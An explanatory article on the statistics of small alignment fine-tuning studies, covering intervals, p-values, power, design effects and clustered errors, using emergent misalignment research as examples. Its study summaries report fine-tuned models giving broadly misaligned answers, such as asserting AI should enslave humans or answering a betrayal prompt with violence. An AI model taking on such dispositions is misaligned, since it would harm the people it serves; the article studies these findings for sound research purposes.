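# Statistical validity of small-sample claims about alignment fine-tuning

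## What a small fine-tuning study measures

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further. A language model is a program that writes text one word or piece of a word at a time, based on its weights, a very large collection of adjustable numbers. Fine-tuning changes these weights using new examples, usually far fewer than the original training used. Companies fine-tune models for customer service or legal research. Researchers also do it to learn how training affects alignment, which is roughly how well a model behaves as its developers and users intend and avoids doing harm.

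Much of this research uses a few dozen to a few thousand training examples, a few dozen test questions, and often a single training run. The conclusions still tend to be broad, such as "training on these examples made the model less aligned". Whether the data can support such a conclusion is a statistical question, and the terms used to answer it are easiest to learn from an example.

### An invented study

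Suppose a researcher wants to teach a model to admit its mistakes. The researcher downloads a starting model, which its developer has already trained as an assistant, and writes a fine-tuning set of 200 short conversations in which an assistant points out an error in its own earlier answer. Training software feeds these conversations to the model in small batches and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch, which makes the model more likely to produce the answers the researcher wrote.

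A training run is the whole process from starting model to finished model, and part of it is random. The software shuffles the examples. In LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, the software also picks random starting values for some of the added weights. A single number, called the seed, determines these random choices, so a different seed gives a somewhat different model even when the examples and settings are the same.

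To test the model, the researcher writes 40 more conversations, each ending just after the assistant has made a mistake that the user has not noticed. These items are held out, meaning that none of them was in the fine-tuning set, so the model cannot score well by repeating an answer from training. The researcher collects one response per item from both the starting model and the fine-tuned model, 80 in all. Because a model normally picks its words partly at random, the same item can produce a frank response on one run and an evasive one on the next. The researcher then instructs a second language model, the judge, to label each response "aligned" if it discloses the mistake and "misaligned" if it does not.

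The starting model gives 30 aligned responses out of 40 (75%), and the fine-tuned model gives 36 (90%). Eight items switch from misaligned to aligned, two switch the other way, and 30 keep their label. The researcher concludes that 200 examples are enough to make a model more honest.

These sizes are realistic. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, fine-tuned a small OpenAI model on 200 scatological but harmless answers, asked it eight questions 200 times each, and used another OpenAI model as the judge.

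### Emergent misalignment

That post belongs to a line of work on emergent misalignment, the appearance of broad misaligned behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) revisit their 2025 experiment that introduced the phenomenon. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance asserting that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its responses were misaligned, against none from the starting model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the figure was 6% on a longer list fixed in advance. The team also trained control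 fine-tunes, runs that match the one under study except for the feature said to cause the effect. Training on secure code did not produce similar behaviour, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found the effect on both seeds in only 2 of 12 open-source models, but it could be stark where it appeared. They gave one model the start of a sentence about being betrayed by someone the speaker had trusted. After training on secure code, the model completed it by ending the friendship, whereas after training on insecure code it completed it by going after the person with a gun. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the emergent misalignment result.

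### Interval, p-value and power

The fine-tuned model in the invented study scored 36 out of 40, but another 40 items of the same kind might have given 33 or 38. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, in this case about 77% to 96%. The 95% describes the method of calculation. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, provided that all the assumptions behind the calculation held. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying between 77% and 96%. Few people interpret confidence intervals correctly. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies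 of how students, researchers and professionals interpret statistics. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about an interval. About 2% marked all six as false, and the more experienced participants did no better.

A p-value is calculated by assuming a hypothesis, usually that the treatment did nothing. It is the probability of getting data at least as inconsistent with that hypothesis as the observed data, if the hypothesis and every other assumption of the calculation are true. In the invented study, ten items changed their label, eight in one direction and two in the other. If the fine-tuning had done nothing, each would have been equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. Ten tosses split eight to two, or more unevenly, about 11% of the time, so the p-value is 0.11. This does not mean that there is an 11% probability that the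 fine-tuning had no effect. Many researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so the invented study's 15-point rise is not significant by that convention.

The study may never have had much chance of reaching significance. Statistical power is the probability, calculated before a study begins, that the test will be significant if an effect of a stated size exists. Suppose the training turns one item in five from misaligned to aligned and one in twenty the other way, raising the share of aligned responses by 15 percentage points. With 40 items and one response to each, the p-value would fall below 0.05 just over a third of the time. Researchers often aim for 80%. At that level, a test would miss a real effect of the stated size 20% of the time, but this does not mean that a researcher who finds no significant effect has a 20% chance of being wrong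 to conclude there is none. Even with 80% power, studies of the same real effect can often appear to conflict. Greenland and colleagues calculate that two such studies will both reach significance at most 64% of the time, and that only one will in 32% of cases.

### Where chance and error enter

The interval and the p-value above account for chance in the choice of the 40 items and in the model's responses. Both calculations treat the rest of the study as fixed and correct, although much of it was neither.

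Another author would have written a different set of 200 training examples, and unintended features of the examples can drive the result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that, after models were made misaligned, a small number of aligned examples seemed to reverse the change almost at once. Most of that quick recovery came from a difference in response length in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

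Results also depend on the random seed, by an amount that varies between set-ups. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained each model five times, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled a 0.73 share of unsafe requests after one run and 0.82 after another. Sometimes one run differs sharply from the rest. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of training a model to reason in Greek, two of three runs scored near 76 and the third scored 68.7. But when Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, repeated several fine-tunes on harmful medical advice with a second seed, the results agreed within their intervals. A researcher with only one run cannot tell which of these situations applies.

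NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, separates accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. If the invented researcher cares only about those 40 conversations, the choice of items adds no uncertainty. But the claim was about honesty, so the 40 stand in for thousands that the researcher could have written, and small sets are unreliable stand-ins. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compares alignment scores, on a 0 to 100 scale, across points in training. With 24 questions, the largest discrepancy of the kind under study was 16 to 17 points, even with each question asked 100 times. With more than 200 questions, it was 2 to 5 points.

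Asking again does reduce a different source of noise, the randomness in the model's responses. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions and which repetition cannot remove. Kaplan measured prediction noise by asking each of 40 model configurations the same 180 questions about self-interested behaviour twice. The models did not change between rounds, so the true difference was zero, but the two aligned rates typically differed by about 3 percentage points. A rise in the misalignment rate from 0.4% to 0.9% after fine-tuning, Kaplan's example, may therefore not reflect a real change in the model.

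Results also depend on the judge, which can be consistent and still be wrong, or at least disagree with other judges. Schreiber and Goldstein had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 score the same responses more than once and got identical scores 94% of the time, but its agreement with a judge from OpenAI was only moderate. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), about one evaluation outcome in four depended on which judge the researchers had picked. Adding test items does not fix this. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows that the usual standard error, the basic measure of how far an estimate is likely to stray by chance, leaves out the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions, and that the understatement gets worse as the data grow. In Messing's applications to safety and ideology, the usual standard error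 was 53% to 70% too small.

Finally, the published result depends on what the researcher chooses to report. The hypothetical researcher might have tried two judges, or tested flattery and caution as well as honesty, and written up the comparison that looked best. Greenland and colleagues stress that interpreting a p-value requires assuming that nobody selected it for its size. The p-value alone can't show whether that assumption holds. Selection also inflates effects even when researchers act in good faith. In a preliminary run across seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan saw self-interested answers shift by about 18 points, one of the two clearest changes, and chose that behaviour for the main experiment. With newly written questions, the shift was 12 points. The early interval included the later figure, and one should expect some shrinkage when a large first result is the reason for looking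 again.

### Why small studies are common, and what they are good for

Good test items are expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) observe in *Position* that specialised tests of language models often have only tens to hundreds of items per task, because each item needs expert work. One collection of 510 labelled contracts, annotated by law students and reviewed by experienced attorneys, cost an estimated $2 million. Test questions about alignment are usually cheaper to write, but a careful one still needs an answer that no reasonable reviewer would dispute. Kaplan checked every question for this, among other criteria. Training also costs money, and Fraser and colleagues name computing cost as the reason researchers usually run such experiments just once.

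Small studies are also quick. The original work for *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* took an afternoon. That is a sensible amount of time to give a surprising idea, since a large effect does not need a large study. If a starting model gives no misaligned responses to 40 items and the fine-tuned model gives eight, the coin-toss calculation yields a p-value below 0.01. With a trustworthy judge, one such result is fair evidence that this particular fine-tuned model differs from its starting model, but it does not show how often other runs would give the same result.

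Small studies can also help plan larger ones. Messing found that a small pilot is enough to estimate how much error the judge and its instructions contribute, and to project whether additional money is better spent on more items or more judges. In one application, allocating the same budget according to those projections roughly halved the estimation error.

Such problems take little work to correct. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, commented on the forum post that fine-tuning on harmless data can by itself produce misalignment rates of 1% to 2% on tests like these. He suggested a comparison with a model trained on similar questions with ordinary answers. The author trained one, and it gave fewer harmful responses than the scatological model. However, the author noted that the scatological answers had been further from the model's usual output at the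 start, so training on them had changed the model more.

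## State the claim and count the independent observations

"Fine-tuning on insecure code makes models misaligned" can mean at least four things: that this is possible, that it happened to one particular model, that it happens on average with this training data, or that it happens to language models in general. To support each claim, a researcher has to repeat a different part of the study.

### Four claims

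One sound case is enough to show that an effect can happen, and the GPT-4o experiment by Betley and colleagues provided one for fine-tuning on insecure code. The questions can be hand-picked because the claim is not about how often the effect occurs. A sound case needs enough responses to rule out a fluke, a control fine-tune, and a person who reads some of the responses to check the judge.

A researcher who claims that one particular model changed has to test it on multiple items. The model's weights are fixed once training ends, so a second training run would provide no information about this model. The uncertainty comes from which items the researcher happened to write and, to a lesser extent, from randomness in the responses.

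A claim about the average effect of a fine-tuning set requires more than one training run. Forty items answered by one fine-tuned model are 40 observations of that model but only one observation of the fine-tuning set's effect. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a pilot that compared two training conditions with three seeds. The differences for the three seeds were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, and the 95% interval for their average runs from -0.023 to 0.069. If the conditions were equivalent, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and all three would have the same sign one time in four. The p-value is therefore 0.25, the lowest this test can give with three seeds, however many prompts each model answers.

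If the claim is about insecure code in general, not just one collection of 6,000 tasks, the researcher also has to repeat the experiment with other sets of insecure code. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did the equivalent without fine-tuning in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They induced emergent misalignment by putting eight harmful answers in the prompt, either as examples of how the assistant replies or as documents to consult, and repeated the comparison with ten separate sets of answers about risky investments. The misalignment rate was higher with the examples for all ten sets, by 11 to 41 percentage points. If the format made no difference, all ten sets would favor the same format with a probability of only 2 in 1,024, so the result does not depend on one unlucky choice of text.

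Claims about models in general require many starting models. Schreiber and Goldstein scored more than a million responses, but their finding that larger models are more prone to emergent misalignment is based on 13 models. They warn that two large models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, could be responsible for the correlation, and that the effect of size is hard to separate from that of model family. Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so 13 models may provide fewer than 13 independent observations.

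Narrowing the claim is often the easiest remedy. With one training run and 40 items, the researcher in the invented study could write that "this model became more likely to admit mistakes in conversations like these", if the data supported it. The researcher would need several runs, fine-tuning sets and starting models to claim that "training on admissions of error makes models more honest".

### Many responses to few questions

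The forum study of scatological answers asked each model eight questions 200 times each, but the resulting 1,600 responses are not independent observations. If a question about ruling the world tends to draw out misaligned answers, all 200 responses to it share that tendency. After the first few dozen, the researcher learns little more from them about how the model answers other questions.

Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, r, which measures how alike two responses to the same item are compared with responses to different items. It is 0 if the choice of item makes no difference and 1 if every response to an item gets the same label. With m responses to each item, the design effect is

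1 + (m - 1)r

The effective sample size is the number of responses divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent responses that would be equally informative. The formula follows from the variance of an average, which is the square of its standard error. The variance of a sum of m responses has one term for each response and one for each of the m(m - 1) ordered pairs. Each pair term is r times as large as a single-response term, and would be zero if the responses were independent.

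For eight questions asked 200 times each, the design effect is 20.9 if r is 0.1, so the 1,600 responses are equivalent to about 77 independent ones. If r is 0.3, the design effect is 60.7 and they are equivalent to about 26. Asking the same questions more times hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 8/r, which is 80 in the first case and about 27 in the second.

| Design | Responses | Effective sample size, r = 0.1 | Effective sample size, r = 0.3 |
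|---|---|---|---|
| 8 items, 10 responses each | 80 | 42 | 22 |
| 8 items, 200 responses each | 1,600 | 77 | 26 |
| 8 items, 1,000 responses each | 8,000 | 79 | 27 |
| 40 items, 1 response each | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 200 items, 8 responses each | 1,600 | 941 | 516 |

The last row shows the design of a test in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026). It uses as many responses as the eight-question design but counts as at least 12 times as many independent observations. If r is 0.3, even 40 items with one response each count as more independent observations than eight items with 1,000 responses each.

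Values of r in this range are easy to produce. Suppose half of all suitable questions never elicit a misaligned response from a model, and the other half elicit one 40% of the time. The overall misalignment rate is 20%, so the variance of a single response is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The variance of the rates between questions is 0.04. Since r is the share of the total variance that lies between questions, it is 0.04/0.16, or 0.25. Eight such questions asked 200 times each give about as much information as 32 independent responses, and an approximate 95% interval extends 14 points either side of the estimate. A researcher who treated all 1,600 responses as independent would report an interval extending only 2 points either side.

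*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and excessive agreement in Google's Gemini models, tested eight model variants on the same 350 prompts under three conditions and treated the resulting 8,830 responses as independent. However, the correlation within prompts was 0.171, which gives a design effect of 5.15 and an effective sample size of about 1,716. The published intervals were too narrow by a factor of about 2.3, although every main effect had the same direction in an analysis by prompt.

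The formula also applies when a judge scores the same response repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between repeated ratings of one item, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

Published results sometimes count failures in one unit and give the total in another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a safety disclosure in which a developer sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the disclosure did not give the number of bad ones among the 1,640. The rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each flagged prompt produced one bad response, to 1.2%, if each produced five.

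### Noise from the items and noise from the responses

The total variance of a single response is the sum of two parts:

total variance = variance between items + average variance within an item

Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* calls the first part data noise and the second prediction noise. Asking each item K times divides only the second part by K, whereas adding items shrinks both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which questions range evenly from those a model always gets wrong to those it always gets right. In that example, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and asking six times cuts it by five-ninths, but no number of responses can cut it by more than two-thirds.

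Miller advises against reducing prediction noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature zero, a model always gets a true-or-false question right if it would otherwise have answered it correctly 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it would have answered it correctly 40% of the time. Its responses to each item stop varying, but the variance between items triples in Miller's example. Sida Wang found the same tradeoff in real results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

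Wang mostly measured the difference between two models on the same questions, where repeated sampling helps more because subtracting one model's score from the other's removes the effect of question difficulty that both models share. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of the standard error from sampling. For two series of models trained from the same starting point and tested on 500 software tasks, it was about a sixth. Variances are squares of standard errors, so in the software case about 1/37 of the variance of the difference lay between items, equivalent to an r of 0.03. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points to reach significance when Wang ignored the pairing and used one response per question. Comparing them question by question lowered this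 to 8 points, and averaging over many responses as well lowered it to between 2 and 4.

A researcher who compares a model before and after fine-tuning can therefore gain a lot from repeated sampling if the training shifts most items by a similar amount. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, and emergent misalignment seems to behave differently. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment with the eight original questions and compared alignment scores after training on insecure and secure code. The gap was 32.1 points for "What is your wish?" and 29.9 points for a question about being ruler of the world, but only 2.1 points for a question from someone who has had enough of their husband. Treating each question as one observation gives a 95% interval of about 10 points either side of the average gap, and sampling more answers to the same eight questions would not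 narrow it much. The overall gap was 11.7 points on these eight questions but 6.5 points on a list of 48.

### Clustered standard errors

The design effect is most useful for planning. Once the results are in, a researcher can calculate a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlation actually present in the data. Social scientists developed the method, and Miller introduced it to language model evaluation. A cluster is a group of observations that may resemble one another, such as all the responses to one item. The researcher subtracts the overall average from every score, sums the differences within each cluster, squares each sum, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of scores. The standard error grows if the scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, because their differences add up. If the scores are unrelated, the differences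 largely cancel and the result is close to the usual standard error.

Miller applied this to Anthropic models on three published tests. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates 250 mathematics problems into several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Sharing a passage or problem can therefore increase the standard error a lot or very little, so a researcher has to measure the correlation.

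When every item has the same number of responses, a simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. The researcher averages the responses to each item and treats the averages as the data, so eight questions asked 200 times each become eight numbers. Liu and colleagues averaged repeated responses this way.

Items can also be related to each other. Liu and colleagues' 64 questions include some that differ only in format and several similar ones about the assistant's persona. They repeated their analysis on a stricter subset of 35 questions, grouped these into 16 families by meaning and gave each family equal weight. The effect was still about 27 points, so near-duplicates did not cause it. Schreiber and Goldstein's own test has 240 prompts with three responses each, and they give the sample size as 720. But they wrote only five to eight prompts by hand in each of eight categories, had a language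 model generate variations and selected the final set from these. If variations on one original behave alike, the number of independent items is closer to the number of originals, which is between 40 and 64.

How similarly such variations behave depends on the test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a correlation of about 0.74 between school mathematics problems generated from the same template, but only about 0.035 between software tasks from the same code repository. With a correlation of 0.74, 100 problems, ten from each of ten templates, provide about as much information as 13 independent problems. The usual 95% intervals for that design had a coverage of only 51%, meaning that they contained the true score 51% of the time.

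Clustering the data does not fully solve the problem when there are few clusters. Qiu also built intervals by resampling whole templates, which serves the same purpose as clustered standard errors. Coverage rose to 85% with ten templates, still short of 95%. For software tasks from two repositories, coverage was 53%, and for tasks from one it was zero, because one cluster contains no information about how clusters differ. A study with eight questions is in the range where these methods are unreliable.

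Qiu corrects for clustering by estimating r from other data and multiplying the width of the usual interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for the clustered mathematics designs. But the other data must include enough items. When Qiu estimated r from six original questions, predictions of how much clustering would increase the spread of scores were off by between -38% and +20%. With 15 questions, the errors ranged from -11% to +16%. The correlation also varies between models. A researcher with eight emergent misalignment questions could take r from earlier studies that published results for each question, and should probably try several values.

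### When the items are the whole population

Sometimes the claim is only about the items tested. Sida Wang gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are public, where the aim is to answer only those questions. A company might have a fixed list of 40 requests that its model must always refuse. A replication may test only whether a model behaves as an earlier one did on the same eight questions.

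If a claim covers only the questions tested, the researcher can leave out the variance between questions. In the earlier example with a misalignment rate of 20%, suppose that four of the eight questions have a true rate of 40% and the other four have a true rate of zero. After 200 responses to each question, the 95% interval for the average rate on those eight questions extends less than 2 percentage points either side of the estimate. The same responses give an interval of about 14 points either side for the average rate on questions of that kind in general. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) calculate the two kinds of interval separately in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the full report behind the NIST summary. Two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions without differing significantly on the wider population of similar questions.

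If the researcher would still want to make the same claim after replacing every item with an equally suitable one, the items are a sample and the interval should include their variance. Most claims about alignment are of this kind, but published intervals often leave that variance out. For example, Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 command-line tasks, bases its intervals on repeated attempts at the same tasks. Messing found that these intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on its leaderboard, but separated none once they also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software that connects a model to them.

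### What clustering by item leaves out

A researcher can count the items correctly and still report an interval that is too narrow when one judge with one set of instructions scored every response. Messing found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% below the correct values (40% to 60% in an earlier version of the paper), so the correct ones are roughly two to three times as large. Most of this gap comes from relying on a single judge and set of instructions.

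Messing scored 141 responses to safety prompts with three judges, varying the instructions and repeating each call. Differences between the judges' average scores accounted for 44% of the variance of the overall result, and disagreements between judges about particular items accounted for another 17%. Variation between repeated calls to the same judge contributed less than 0.5%. A study with one judge cannot detect the first two sources, even with clustering by item, because every score reflects the same judge's tendencies.

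Adding items can even make intervals less reliable. Messing built intervals from comparisons of chatbot responses from the website Chatbot Arena, using one judge with one set of instructions. With 100 comparisons, the intervals had reasonable coverage of the average score across all the judges and instructions. With 2,000, coverage fell to 78% because the intervals had narrowed around that one judge's score.

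## Calculate intervals and before-and-after comparisons for a few dozen items

After counting the independent observations, a researcher has to calculate an interval for each rate and run a test for the comparison. The interval in most textbooks performs badly at the sample sizes common in alignment fine-tuning. Better intervals have existed for decades and take one line of code to calculate.

### The textbook interval

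Suppose x of n responses are misaligned, so the observed rate is p = x/n. The usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error. The number 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations approximately follow this curve. Forty yes-or-no labels may be too few for a good approximation.

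If none of 40 responses is misaligned, p and the standard error are both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. That interval wrongly rules out every failure rate above zero, since a model that misbehaves 5% of the time has a 13% chance of getting through 40 items without a failure. If one, two or three of the 40 responses are misaligned, the interval's lower limit is below zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both problems in real results from a 20-question test in which models had to type strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter.

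Such results at least look wrong. More seriously, ordinary-looking intervals often miss the true value. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the exact coverage of the textbook interval in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*. When the true rate is 50%, a nominal 95% interval has a coverage of 95.1% with 17 observations but only 91.9% with 40. This happens because counts are whole numbers. With 14 misaligned responses out of 40, the interval stops at 49.8%, just short of the true rate, and by symmetry the interval for 26 also misses. Together, these two counts occur about 4% of the time. Small changes in the true rate have similar effects. With 100 observations, coverage is 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6% and 91.1% if it is 10.7%.

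Many textbooks allow the formula if the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5, or at least 10. Forty observations at a true rate of 50% have an expected 20 of each, so the researcher could have used the formula under either version of this rule.

### Wilson, exact and Bayesian intervals

The textbook formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which is why it collapses when that rate is zero. Edwin Wilson proposed an alternative in 1927. For every possible true rate, it calculates the standard error that this rate would produce, and keeps the rate if the observed one lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. With no misaligned responses out of 40, a true rate of 8.8% would give a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. The observed 0% is exactly 1.96 standard errors below it, so 8.8% is the upper limit. Solving the resulting quadratic equation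 gives the general formula:

centre = (x + 1.92)/(n + 3.84)

half-width = 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)/(n + 3.84)

The fine-tuned model in the invented study gave 4 misaligned responses out of 40. The interval for its misaligned rate has a centre of 5.92/43.84, or 13.5%, and a half-width of 9.5 points, so it runs from 4.0% to 23.1%. Subtracting both limits from 100% gives the interval for its aligned rate, about 77% to 96%. The formula pulls the centre from the observed 10% towards 50%, which keeps the limits between 0% and 100%.

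The Clopper-Pearson, or exact, interval uses the binomial distribution directly instead of a bell curve. If x responses are misaligned, the upper limit is the true rate at which x or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which x or more would. With no misaligned responses out of 40, the upper limit solves (1 − rate)^40 = 0.025, which again gives 8.8%. Software finds the limits for other counts from the beta distribution. The interval's coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate, but this guarantee makes it wider, and Brown and colleagues consider it too wide for most practical work.

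A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what the researcher believes about the rate before seeing the data. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After the data come in, the updated distribution, or posterior, is

Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures)

where a "success" is whichever outcome the researcher is counting. For a misalignment rate with 4 misaligned responses out of 40, this is Beta(5, 37). The usual interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. Unlike a confidence interval, it does contain the true rate with a probability of 95%, provided that the researcher accepts the prior.

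| Misaligned responses | Textbook | Wilson | Exact | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.8% | 0% to 8.8% | 0.06% to 8.6% |
| 1 of 40 | −2.3% to 7.3% | 0.4% to 12.9% | 0.06% to 13.2% | 0.6% to 12.9% |
| 4 of 40 | 0.7% to 19.3% | 4.0% to 23.1% | 2.8% to 23.7% | 4.1% to 23.1% |
| 10 of 40 | 11.6% to 38.4% | 14.2% to 40.2% | 12.7% to 41.2% | 14.2% to 40.3% |

The three better intervals mostly agree. The textbook interval is lower than all three in every row, which matters in safety work because it makes rare failures look rarer. For 40 observations or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100% than the uniform prior does. For larger samples, they suggest adding two successes and two failures to the data, then using the textbook formula. This method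 is easy to remember and gives an interval close to Wilson's.

All these intervals assume independent observations. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested models on games, with repeated trials that shared a prompt and a history. Intervals that allowed for this dependence were typically 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals, and 7.6 times as wide when the researchers pooled the models. A rough correction is to use the effective sample size in Wilson's formula. In the earlier example with a misalignment rate of 20% and an effective sample size of 32, the corrected interval runs from about 10% to 37%, though it is still approximate because there are only eight questions.

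### No failures observed

Safety tests often end with no failures. If the true failure rate is q, the probability of this in n independent responses is (1 − q)^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for q gives an upper limit of approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Missing data as data* credits this shortcut, the rule of three, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With 40 responses, the upper limit is 3/40, or 7.5%.

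The Wilson and exact limits are higher, at 8.8%, because a two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end, which is reasonable when the lower limit can only be zero. The two-sided version of the rule is about 3.7/n. Either version is acceptable if the researcher states which one they used. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing harm from medical treatments, recommends the rule of three for samples above 30. For small pilot trials, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* prefers a formula that also works for confidence levels other than 95%. At 99%, for example, the one-sided upper limit for no failures in 40 is 10.9%.

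Suppose an emergent misalignment study fine-tunes a control model on harmless data and gets no misaligned responses to 40 items. A model with a true rate of 2%, the top of the range that Owain Evans gave for harmless fine-tuning, would give no misaligned responses to 40 independent items 45% of the time, so the clean result is no evidence that this control is better than usual. If the control answered only the eight original questions, once each, and again gave no misaligned responses, the upper limit on its true rate would be 32% by the Wilson method and 37% by the exact method.

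The guide to adverse effects also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. An upper limit of 7.5% applies only to prompts like those in the test. If the 40 prompts were too mild to provoke bad behaviour in any model, the calculation would still be correct but much less useful.

### How the methods performed in simulations

In a simulation, researchers set the true success rate, so they can count how often each method's intervals contain it. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000. They applied each method at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and repeated the exercise with five seeds to check that chance in the simulation did not affect the results.

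Even with 100 items, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should have. Under the same assumptions, a direct calculation puts its average coverage at about 50% with three items and 77% with ten. The Wilson interval averages 95.6% with three items and 95.4% with ten. The exact interval is too cautious, averaging 99.5% with three items.

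The bootstrap did about as badly as the textbook formula. It draws thousands of new samples from the observed data, with replacement, each the same size as the original, and takes the middle 95% of their averages as the interval. The new samples can only contain responses from the original sample, a limitation that remains even though the method seems to need no assumptions about the shape of the data, which is why researchers like it. If all 40 original responses were aligned, every new sample is also fully aligned and the interval has zero width. Drawing more samples does not help, and Bowyer and colleagues already used 10,000 for each interval. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran separate simulations for tests with fewer than 100 items and also warns against bootstrap intervals.

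Bowyer and colleagues also tried replacing 1.96 with a larger number from the t-distribution, a common correction for small samples. When they compared two independent models this way, coverage improved but the intervals became uselessly wide. When questions came in related groups, a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group gave correct coverage in small samples, while ordinary and clustered standard errors did not.

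The main simulation favoured the Bayesian intervals because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the intervals used as a prior. Their average coverage was therefore mathematically guaranteed to be exactly 95%, so for them the simulation could confirm only that the code worked. The paper's appendix reports more informative tests, which kept the uniform prior but drew the true rates from distributions centred near 17%, 50% and 83%, or fixed them at 50%, 80% and 95%. In these tests, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide in the smallest samples, but this largely disappeared as the samples grew. Their coverage generally did not fall below that of the textbook interval.

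Bowyer and colleagues accept that the textbook interval works well when its assumptions hold, and they have no complaint about it for tests with thousands of items. But they argue that nobody can say in advance how many items are enough, because this depends on the unknown rate, and that the alternatives are about as easy to use and do no worse in large samples. Figures from Brown and colleagues support them, showing that the textbook interval's coverage can get worse as the sample grows. The slowest Bayesian calculation in Bowyer and colleagues' paper took 200 milliseconds, so speed is little reason to avoid Bayesian methods.

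The objection that priors are subjective is harder to answer. Bowyer and colleagues chose a uniform prior so that the data would determine the interval. They accept that a more informative prior could narrow the interval, but the information needed for one is usually missing or unreliable, and a poorly justified prior can bias the result.

### Uniform priors when failures are rare

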